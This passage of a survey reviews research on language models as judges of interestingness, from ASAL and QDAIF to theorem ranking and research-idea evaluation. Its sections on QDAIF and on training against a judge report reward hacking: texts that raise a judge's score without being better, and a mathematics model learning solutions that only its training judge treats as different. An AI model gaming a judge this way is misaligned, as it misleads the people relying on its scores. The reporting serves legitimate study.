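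Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, separate the two roles. People set a weight $w(t)$ for how much each task matters. The language model does not judge whether tasks are interesting. Before training begins, it estimates how strongly learning one task would help with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program adds up the benefits that a task $m$ could bring to the tasks the agent has not yet mastered:

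$$D(m)=\sum_{t\neq m} w(t)\,\max_{\text{paths } m\to t}\Bigl[\kappa^{\text{length}}\times\text{product of the strengths along the path}\Bigr].$$

The factor $\kappa$, which is at most 1, reduces the value of indirect benefits. Suppose it is 0.9, and collecting wood helps with making a table at strength 0.8, which in turn helps with making a pickaxe at strength 0.5. If the table and the pickaxe each have a weight of 1, collecting wood gets a value of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ from the table and $0.9^2\times0.8\times0.5=0.324$ from the pickaxe, or about 1.04 in total, even if wood itself has a weight of 0. The program combines this value with the importance of the task itself and multiplies the result by the agent's recent learning progress. A separate estimate from the model helps with tasks at which the agent has never succeeded, where past progress gives no information.

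On 256 written goals in Craftax, the method worked best when the researchers wanted the agent to learn one particular task. It made substantial progress on some targets where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When all the goals counted, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole learned behaviours. The method starts from a manageable list of tasks, so people still have to decide what is on the list and how much each task matters. It also does not account for the possibility that learning one task might make the agent worse at another.

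Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that a model trained on human writing could tell a promising direction from a dead end in subjects people have not yet explored, because nobody has written about either. Faldor and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that a model could go well beyond its training data by building on a growing archive of the system's own discoveries, but they leave this for future research. Their experiments had robots cross bridges, push boxes and play football, all of which people have written about at length, so the results don't settle the question.

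## Scoring finished works with a model: ASAL, QDAIF and the effect of optimising for a judge

OMNI uses a language model to choose a task before the agent has practised it. A foundation model can also judge what a system has already made, such as a picture, a story or a proof. The search keeps and builds on whatever the model scores highly, so the model does the job that visitors did on Picbreeder.

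### Searching for simulated life

Researchers in artificial life build simulated worlds with simple rules and watch what emerges. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A world's behaviour is very hard to predict from its rules, so researchers have mostly searched for promising rules through hunches and trial and error. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, automated this search with a method called ASAL.

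ASAL runs a simulation, draws its state as an image at several moments, and passes the images to CLIP, which Ding and colleagues used to score how well images matched a text. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector. The inner product of two vectors, written $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$, is high when the images or texts they represent are similar. In the simplest kind of search, a researcher types a description and ASAL looks for a simulation whose images match it. ASAL can also look for a set of simulations that all differ from one another.

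To look for open-ended simulations, ASAL compares each run with its own past. If $z_T$ is the vector for the image at step $T$, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Bigl[\max_{T'<T}\,\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\Bigr].$$

The program finds the most similar earlier image from the same run for each image, then averages these similarities across the run. A low score means that the simulation keeps producing images unlike any before. A world that flips back and forth between two very different patterns gets a high (poor) score. Each image differs from the one before it, but from the third onwards each exactly matches the image two steps earlier.

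This formula is close to Lehman and Stanley's novelty score with a single nearest neighbour, using CLIP's vector as the behaviour descriptor and the run's own history as the archive. It covers only the novelty half of the definition by Hughes and colleagues, because it doesn't measure whether earlier images help anyone predict later ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness is subjective and that their method moves the subjective part into the choice of a representation that stands in for the observer.

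### What ASAL found

Kumar and colleagues used the open-endedness score to rank 262,144 variants of the Game of Life. In each, a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are. That makes 18 cases with two possible outcomes each, or $2^{18}$ sets of rules, few enough to test them all. The original Game of Life came in the top 5%, which is some evidence that the score tracks what people find interesting. But the top 5% contains about 13,000 sets of rules, so the score is more useful for ruling out variants than for identifying the most interesting one.

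They did not try this search on Lenia (a smooth, continuous relative of the Game of Life) or Boids (simulated birds that steer by watching their neighbours) because early tests suggested that novelty would soon run out in those worlds. They also left out neural cellular automata, which they suspected were too flexible to give meaningful results.

The researchers also searched for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life, where coloured particles attract and repel one another, and found that caterpillars appeared only with at least 1,000 particles. In neural cellular automata, they asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells" and got a rule under which a cell copies itself. The search for variety found many new forms in Lenia that look like cells and bacteria seen under a microscope, and flocks, snakes and circles in Boids.

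To see how much CLIP mattered, they repeated the search for variety with DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, and with a comparison of raw pixels. CLIP's collection seemed slightly closer to human ideas of variety than DINOv2's, and both seemed much better than the pixel version. Because the researchers judged the results themselves, by eye, this only weakly supports the paper's claim that the method measures novelty as people see it.

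### A language model sorts and rates stories

MAP-Elites needs a measure of quality and a set of features, and both are hard to write as formulas for a story. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) get them by questioning a language model. In one experiment with their method, QDAIF, they wanted short stories about a spy and a politician, ranging from romance to horror.

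The program starts with a few hand-written examples. It repeatedly puts stories from the archive in a prompt and has a language model write a similar one. It then asks a model whether the new text is a good story on the requested subject, and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the quality score. It uses a similar question about romance and horror to assign the story to a cell in the grid, then applies the usual MAP-Elites rule to keep or discard it.

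After 2,000 rounds, QDAIF had filled the grid with better-rated texts than four simpler methods, both for stories and for opinions about eating vegetables. But the ratings came from the same model that had guided the search, so Bradley and colleagues also had people rate texts. The raters were co-authors and selected colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each text. They agreed with the model about a text's category in 83% of cases for QDAIF, slightly more often than two raters agreed with each other (80%).

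However, QDAIF was barely ahead of the simplest method in the raters' scores. That method showed the language model the same few examples every time. QDAIF scored 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, and the simple method scored 0.767. The simple method's texts had a higher average quality, 4.13 compared with 3.90. But QDAIF clearly beat a search for quality alone, which scored 0.650 on the combined measure and 3.53 on quality.

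The model's quality scores mostly tracked human opinion, but the correlation dropped for the highest-scoring texts, those between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, meaning that some texts had features that raised the score without making the writing better. A search that keeps the highest scorer in every cell will collect such texts.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them into five genres and five tones, and rated them out of 10. QDAIF scored 130 for quality and variety together, compared with 76 for simply asking for 200 poems, but it left some combinations of genre and tone empty, including limericks. When the researchers had the program name a genre and tone for each rewrite, it did about as well as a version that requested new poems in randomly chosen genres and tones without evolving them. GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same poem differed by at most one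 point, though this consistency doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

People still choose the axes of the grid, and a poor choice can spoil the results. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters.

### Training a model against a judge

QDAIF uses the judge to decide which texts to keep, but does not change the model that writes them. Training a model on a judge's scores does change it, so it can adapt to the judge's peculiarities. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* with a language model that solves mathematics problems. They wanted it to solve the same problem in different ways, for example once with algebra and once with geometry.

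The researchers first needed a trustworthy judge. Seventeen annotators looked at 80 pairs of correct solutions, two annotators to a pair, and decided whether both solutions used the same approach. Each pair's annotators agreed in 64 cases, and the researchers settled the other 16. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. That included 62 of the 64 agreed pairs, so it matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones.

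The judge groups a model's correct solutions by approach. Lee and colleagues used these groups to estimate the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, the estimate fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after training that rewarded only correct answers.

Rewards based on the text of the solutions did not prevent the decline. One such reward was Chen and colleagues' volume formula, which had produced more varied city recommendations. Over three training runs, the average number of approaches was 1.69 with that reward and 1.71 without it. Another method rewarded differences in wording, which increased as training continued, but about 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

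The researchers then rewarded differences in approach directly. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to run throughout training, so they used the cheaper Qwen3.5-35B as the judge and kept GPT-5.2 for the final evaluation. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions and the Qwen judge grouped the correct ones. A solution in a group of $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, $1/n$, or a smoothed version, $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$.

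Suppose all eight solutions are correct, six of them algebraic and two geometric. Under $1/\sqrt{n}$, each algebraic solution gets 0.41 and each geometric one gets 0.71 because its approach is rarer. The gap is wider under $1/n$ (0.17 and 0.50) and narrower under the smoothed version (0.61 and 0.87).

| Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Approaches, held-out GPT judge | Approaches, Qwen judge used in training |
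|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| Correct answers only | 27.8% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| With $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus | 29.7% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| With smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| With $1/n$ bonus | 29.5% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

By the GPT judge's count, all three bonuses left the model with 16% to 20% fewer approaches than training on correct answers alone. By the Qwen judge's count, the smoothed bonus raised the number by only 5%, $1/n$ made almost no difference, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ lowered it slightly.

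GPT counted more approaches than Qwen for the untrained model and for the one trained only on correct answers, but Qwen counted more for every model trained on Qwen's verdicts. In the $1/\sqrt{n}$ run, this reversal happened within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge would treat as different.

Another of their results makes this less certain. They had a third judge, based on Claude Sonnet 5, count approaches for some of the other models. For the model rewarded for varied wording, GPT counted 1.52 approaches and Claude counted 1.76. Neither judge had supplied any of that model's reward, so two judges can differ by about as much as GPT and Qwen did even when the model wasn't trained against either. The experiment also used only one small model. The reward still clearly failed, because variety fell according to the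 judge that the researchers had checked against people.

The lost variety would have been useful. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B answered problems by majority vote among 16 solutions. Its accuracy was 45% when all the solutions followed one approach and 57% when they were spread over four. An open-ended system trained on a judge's ratings of difference could keep getting steady novelty scores while the variety of its output shrank. Its operators would need a second judge, not used in training, to notice.

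### Do different models have the same taste?

A second judge helps only if its preferences differ from the first one's. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models, in the hope that their blind spots are unrelated. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a metaphor, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

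They turned the answers into vectors, measured their similarity, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

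Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from comparing answers to the same request. Their baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

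Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in 3%. They dispute the description of two clusters, but using one metaphor in 90% of answers is hardly more varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so it is still unknown whether models are narrower than people. The researchers collected human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

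Instructions can make some difference. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

All of this evidence concerns what models write, but a judge's job is to choose. Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder gives more direct evidence about choice, because the model that replaced the visitors kept branching from the same few pictures. Writing and judging may also be connected. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models prefer text resembling their own, which is a concern for experiments such as the poetry test, where GPT-4 rated poems it had written. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave quite different counts for one of the mathematics models,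 so judges from different companies don't always make the same mistakes.

### Judging work that divides people

Even a judge that predicts average opinion well may be a poor guide where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments to study this. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. Most preference data has too few raters per item to tell a mediocre answer from a divisive one.

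They then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 language-model judges, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For a judge based on GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.43 over all 750 answers but 0.16 on the 30 that divided people most. The reward models also did worse on disputed answers. Nearly all the judges did worse when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality.

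Part of this drop is statistical. Answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so there is less difference between them to detect, and 30 answers are too few for a precise estimate. A fairer benchmark would be how well half of the raters could predict the other half's averages on the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the similarity results, not this part of the study.

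Even a judge that predicted average ratings perfectly could give a bland story and a divisive one the same score. If everyone rates one story 3 out of 5, while half the readers give another 5 and the other half give it 1, both average 3. In QDAIF, a bland story rated 3.1 would displace the divisive one from its cell, whereas on Picbreeder one enthusiast was enough to keep a picture evolving.

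## Theorems and research ideas: comparing model judgments with what researchers select

Researchers show what they value when they name a theorem instead of leaving it as a numbered lemma, or spend months on one idea and drop another. These choices allow a test that OMNI and OMNI-EPIC lacked, because the people who made them had no part in building the system under test. Silvère Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) uses such choices to check how well a language model or a simple formula can predict which theorems mathematicians single out.

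### A library of 237,000 theorems

Gangloff's main source was Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. It contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand, and people have singled some of them out in three ways:

- Contributors often list the main results at the top of a file. They marked 3,205 theorems in this way.
- Curators keep four lists, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
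- The notes attached to 1,684 theorems call them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

The three selections hardly overlap. For each theorem, Gangloff measured 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how much it surprises a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it, and the range of mathematical areas it draws on. Proofs are longer in some areas than in others, so each measurement became a percentile $\varphi_k(x)$ within the theorem's own area. The theorem's score is a weighted sum,

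$$I(x)=\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x),$$

with weights $w_k$ fitted to the choices people had made and tested on files left out of the fitting.

The other judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that had not been trained on these choices. Gangloff prompted it to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff removed the theorems' names because they could have revealed which ones were famous.

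### How well the choices can be predicted

Gangloff compared the methods by how likely each was to rank a theorem that people had singled out above an unselected one from the same area. Guessing gives a ranking score of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a method gives two selected theorems scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three others in the same area scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first selected theorem scores higher than all three others and the second scores higher than two, so the method orders 5 of the 6 pairs correctly and its ranking score is 0.83.

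| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| 15 features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

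No single feature did as well as all 15 together. That counts against systems that rank theorems by one quantity, such as proof length relative to statement length.

The features also beat the language model in all three columns, but they used the proof, which the model had not seen. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, Gangloff showed the model the proof as well, and its ranking scores rose by 0.03 to 0.05. The model then did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists (0.820 compared with 0.775). Combining the model with the features still gave the best results.

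Gangloff attributes the model's lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. A system exploring new mathematics could not rely on this advantage, because its theorems would not be in the canon yet. In a separate test, the model had to pick out the results that authors of research papers state in their introductions. It did no worse on papers posted after its release (0.702) than on older ones (0.674), so memory of particular papers does not seem to explain its success.

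Adding later use to the 15 features changed the ranking scores by at most 0.003. An open-ended system therefore loses little by having to decide what to keep before anyone has used it. But the resulting list would be worse than the ranking scores suggest. Only about 1 in 74 theorems is marked, so the top-scoring tenth of the library would be mostly unmarked theorems even if it contained every marked one.

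### Singled out and interesting

People single out theorems for reasons other than interest. They name and cite a well-known author's results more often than equally good results by an obscure one. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. A contributor who writes a file on a dull subject can still list its main results. Mathematicians may also overlook an interesting lemma inside a long proof.

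Gangloff needs only the weaker assumption that a group is more likely to single out theorems it finds more interesting. The biases also differ between groups. Fame may influence which theorems get names, but it has little to do with which results a contributor lists at the top of a file, so a pattern found in all three selections probably doesn't come from one such bias. This defence is reasonable, although none of the selections comes with the reasons behind it.

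A greater difficulty is that even the unselected theorems in Mathlib were worth someone's time to write down. An exploring program also produces many statements that nobody would bother to write down, including slight variations on a good theorem. To imitate such output, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 selected theorems, and kept the variants that a program could prove. The task was to pick out the original from a group of statements, usually six.

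The features ranked the original first in 55% of groups, but most of that success came from measuring how unlikely a language model rates a statement after reading the preceding part of the file. That part was written to lead up to the original theorem, so it helped identify the original. Without this clue, the features succeeded in 33% of groups and the language-model judge in 34%, compared with 21% for guessing. The features' small advantage over guessing mostly disappeared on kinds of variant they had not been fitted to.

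New definitions were even harder to judge. In predicting which definitions contributors had marked as important, the features reached only 0.609 and the language model 0.549. Later use was the best predictor at 0.677, although it added nothing for theorems. Definitions resemble the stepping stones on Picbreeder, since much of their value lies in what other people later build with them. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

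### Shared taste or shared habit

Contributors, curators and the people who name theorems might each value different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one common set of weights to all three selections and compared it with weights fitted to each selection separately. If $A_0$ is the ranking score with the common weights and $A_c$ is the score with a group's own weights, the common weights keep this share of the signal:

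$$\frac{A_0-0.5}{A_c-0.5}.$$

For theorems marked as main results, the two scores are 0.758 and 0.783, so the share is $0.258/0.283$, or 91%. The share is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The common weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and depend on a long chain of earlier results from several areas.

Weights fitted to all areas of mathematics together predicted the choices slightly better than separate weights for each area, such as algebra or probability. Individual mathematicians did differ in taste, but these differences were small compared with what everyone shared. Among about 500 prolific authors, preferences estimated from two halves of one person's papers resembled each other four to six times as much as preferences estimated from two random sets of papers in the same field.

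Even this much agreement could still come from habit, since the people who made all three selections had similar training and learned the same famous theorems. Gangloff therefore applied the common weights to two other proof libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which have their own communities and use different logical systems. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, the weights from Mathlib scored 0.769, almost as high as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.778). On HOL Light's theorems named after people, they scored 0.749, higher than weights fitted to HOL Light (0.715).

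These tests are not fully independent, because all three libraries use the same list of 100 theorems, and theorems named after people, such as Sylow's, keep those names in any library. The results show that the weights transfer between proof languages, but not that people with a different mathematical tradition would choose the same theorems. The weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on Metamath theorems with other kinds of name, many of which are elementary rules such as the commutative law. Gangloff concludes only that interestingness becomes more objective the more widely it is shared, and accepts that nobody can test whether it is shared beyond people who do mathematics today.

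The features also depend heavily on proofs that spell out every step. In about 20,000 ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone scored 0.529 at predicting which results the authors put in their introductions, while the language model scored 0.669.

### Asking people to rate problems

Asking people to rate how interesting something is avoids having to infer why they selected it. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with college mathematics experience to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest. Each person rated ten problems and had to think about each for at least a minute. Twelve language models then rated the same problems, most of them 20 times each.

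The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. Average ratings from half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the group about as well as other people did. But there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", a deliberately dull control that would have made agreement easier if it counted towards the result.

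The models were worse at reproducing how much people disagreed. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to match another. Two halves of the human ratings differed by 9.5 points, while the models' ratings differed from the human ones by 12.4 to 21.9. Mixing the ratings of four models reduced the difference to 9.1. A system meant to keep problems that some people love and others dislike would therefore probably do better with several judges than with one.

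Reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, also almost always rated hard problems as interesting. Their difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for people. If such a model chose the next problem, it would mostly choose the harder one.

The most worrying result for open-ended systems is that models could not reliably predict which model-written problems people would find interesting. People did find many of these problems interesting once the researchers had removed the invalid ones, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 across the three models that wrote them. The correlation between human and model ratings ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 on problems written by people, but the best judge reached only 0.34 on model-written problems, which could have been chance. The lower figure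 matters more because an open-ended system has to judge what models have written. When the researchers mapped the problems by meaning, the model-written ones formed separate clusters from the human ones, which may be why agreement did not carry over.

### Systems that rate their own research ideas

Automated research systems already rely on models' judgments of interestingness. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which a language model generates an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The model receives a prompt to act as an ambitious doctoral student, along with the ideas it has already generated. It then proposes another idea and rates that idea's "Interestingness" from 1 to 10, but the prompt does not define the term.

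A later account of the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), describes how the model similarly rates its own ideas for novelty, feasibility and interestingness. The model also has to search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to check that an idea is new. This search provides outside evidence about novelty, but not about whether anyone would find the idea interesting.

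The designers influence the answer through the rest of the prompt. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the prompt asks for ideas "resembling exciting grant proposals" that start from a simple and elegant question. The ideas must fit an academic laboratory's budget and lead to papers that top machine-learning conferences would publish. A model that follows these instructions would mark down even a very useful idea if conferences tend to reject that kind of research.

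### Research leaders rate 4,451 ideas

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, to rate project ideas written by GPT-4. They invited 267 leaders, and 110 took part, nearly all of them in the natural sciences. GPT-4 wrote up to 48 ideas for each leader, each proposing a collaboration with another researcher whose name the leader did not see. The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

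The average rating was 2.40, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5. These ratings measure whether an idea deserves further thought, which is a lower standard than committing to pursue it.

The low average may reflect the raters more than GPT-4. In a smaller comparison, seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of material, and six group leaders rated them without knowing their source. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50, and the newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, differences too small to mean much. But the students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, conditions in which researchers seldom find their best ideas.

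Gu and Krenn also tested whether a model could predict the ratings. They showed GPT-4o pairs of ideas, along with some of the leader's recent paper titles, and asked which idea the leader would find more interesting. Tens of thousands of these comparisons produced a ranking of 2,996 ideas. The chance that a highly rated idea ranked above one that was not highly rated was 0.67. A small neural network trained on the leaders' own ratings reached 0.63. Its inputs were not the text of the ideas, only data on how scientific concepts appear together in papers and how often people cite those papers. Among its top five ideas, 49% had received a 4 or 5, twice the overall share. Either method could help someone shorten a long list, but the leader would not have rated about half the top ideas highly.

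Leaders gave higher ratings to ideas closer to their own field. The study can't show whether they found distant ideas less interesting or merely less relevant to their work. Either way, a judge trained on such ratings could learn to recommend what people already do.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Even experts may misjudge an idea they have only read. A Stanford University group tested this in two stages. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel and slightly less feasible.

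Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each worked for about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced the idea. The scores run from 1 to 10.

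| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure until people tried them, when the ranking reversed. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be chance, but their scores fell further on all four measures, and that difference is statistically significant.

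Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poorly chosen measures. One AI idea had impressed a reviewer because it included an evaluation by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for that. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

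Experts' scores before and after execution were only weakly related for most measures, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to end up with lower excitement scores. A model of interestingness that perfectly matched experts' first impressions would predict the later scores no better. The study covers only new ways of prompting language models, and its AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It is therefore weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas, but judging ideas before they are executed probably remains unreliable.

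### Comparing proposals with the research people went on to do

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) argues for comparing whole collections of model ideas with published papers instead of grading ideas one by one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models access to the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals as a whole with papers that researchers published between January and August 2026.

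For each paper, the program retrieved the most similar proposals, and a language model checked whether any of them shared its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Rarer kinds of match counted for more. Researchers in the same field also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with each other to find a human level of agreement. The proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. A large gap remained even when two of the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

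Models agreed with researchers about problems more often than about solutions. For example, one 2026 paper dealt with language models made of many parts called experts. Only a few experts are needed at a time, and the computer wastes time fetching them from storage. The paper's solution was to retrain the model to keep using experts it had used recently. A proposal on the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts it would need, so that the computer could fetch them early.

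To find out whether the unmatched proposals were missed opportunities, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the chance of success at 71 on average for the papers, 54 for proposals with a matching paper, and 47 for unmatched proposals. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. Agreement with the field is still not the same as quality, since Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas, received the lowest ratings from reviewers.

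That conclusion seems too strong. The published papers described completed work, but nobody had tried the proposed ideas and dropped those that failed. Reviewers guessed that an AI had written the proposal in 86% of proposal reviews, which may have lowered the scores. They were also predicting success from a description, which Si and colleagues had found unreliable. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, not the strongest available in 2026.

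A narrower test gave more favourable results. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models the goal and results of a recent paper and asked them to choose between two next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. In one case, about software that searches biomedical research, the paper's authors had recommended giving it tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve or redirect its decisions. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders, to reveal any preference for whichever option came first.

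The models chose the researchers' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They chose the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. For the rest, their answer changed with the order of the options. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the alternative, so a group of models voting on what to study next could agree on something other than what the researchers wanted.

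But the authors' choice is a preference, not a correct answer, so Trehan and Chopra don't count disagreement with it as an error. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices on some of the same pairs and agreed with the authors 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models'.

### Training a judge on results or citations

Researchers can also train a judge to predict how an idea will turn out. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models learned to predict which of two ideas would perform better in experiments, and trained models with 8 billion parameters beat much larger general-purpose ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems can already, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research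 ideas will succeed. Systems could use such forecasts to discard ideas that sound exciting but probably won't work, which could reduce the problem that Si and colleagues found. The forecasts don't settle which successes are worth having, because the goal of each experiment is already fixed.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) measures value by citations. The researchers trained a judge model on citation data to recognize which papers the research community had taken up, and its predictions held for later years and for fields it had not trained on. They then used the judge's verdicts as a reward to train a second model to propose ideas, and its ideas scored higher for potential impact than those of strong general-purpose models. Training against a judge carries the risk that Lee and colleagues found with mathematical solutions, where a model learned to meet its judge's criteria without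 producing the variety they wanted.

Citations may also be the wrong target for anyone who wants ideas that scientists find interesting. In Gu and Krenn's study, the group leaders gave an average rating of 2.35 to ideas combining concepts that a separate model predicted would attract many citations, and 2.45 to ideas built on random pairs of concepts. That difference was close to what chance could produce, but a clearer pattern supported the same conclusion. Ideas built on already heavily cited concepts had higher predicted citations but tended to interest the leaders less. A system rewarded for citations could therefore favour popular topics that the people best placed to pursue them find uninteresting.

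## Absolute Zero: a language model sets its own coding problems

A judge trained on citations still learns from people's choices. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without such choices. They had a language model write its own programming problems and then solve them, and rewarded it for writing problems it could solve only some of the time. Language models already improve at mathematics and coding by practising on problems with checkable answers, but somebody has to collect those problems. Zhao and colleagues also worry that a model more capable than people would learn little from problems people set.

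### One model writes and solves the problems

This kind of training is a form of self-play, in which a model learns by interacting with itself. As the proposer, the model writes problems, and as the solver, it answers them. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. One program in the paper takes a list of numbers, replaces each number using a small table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays the same), and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3 it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. A program like this can give rise to three types of problem:

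- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the list, and has to predict the output, 4.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and has to find a list that produces it. Any such list counts, so a list containing only the number 4 would also be correct.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several lists with their outputs and a short message about the program. It has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for lists it hasn't seen.

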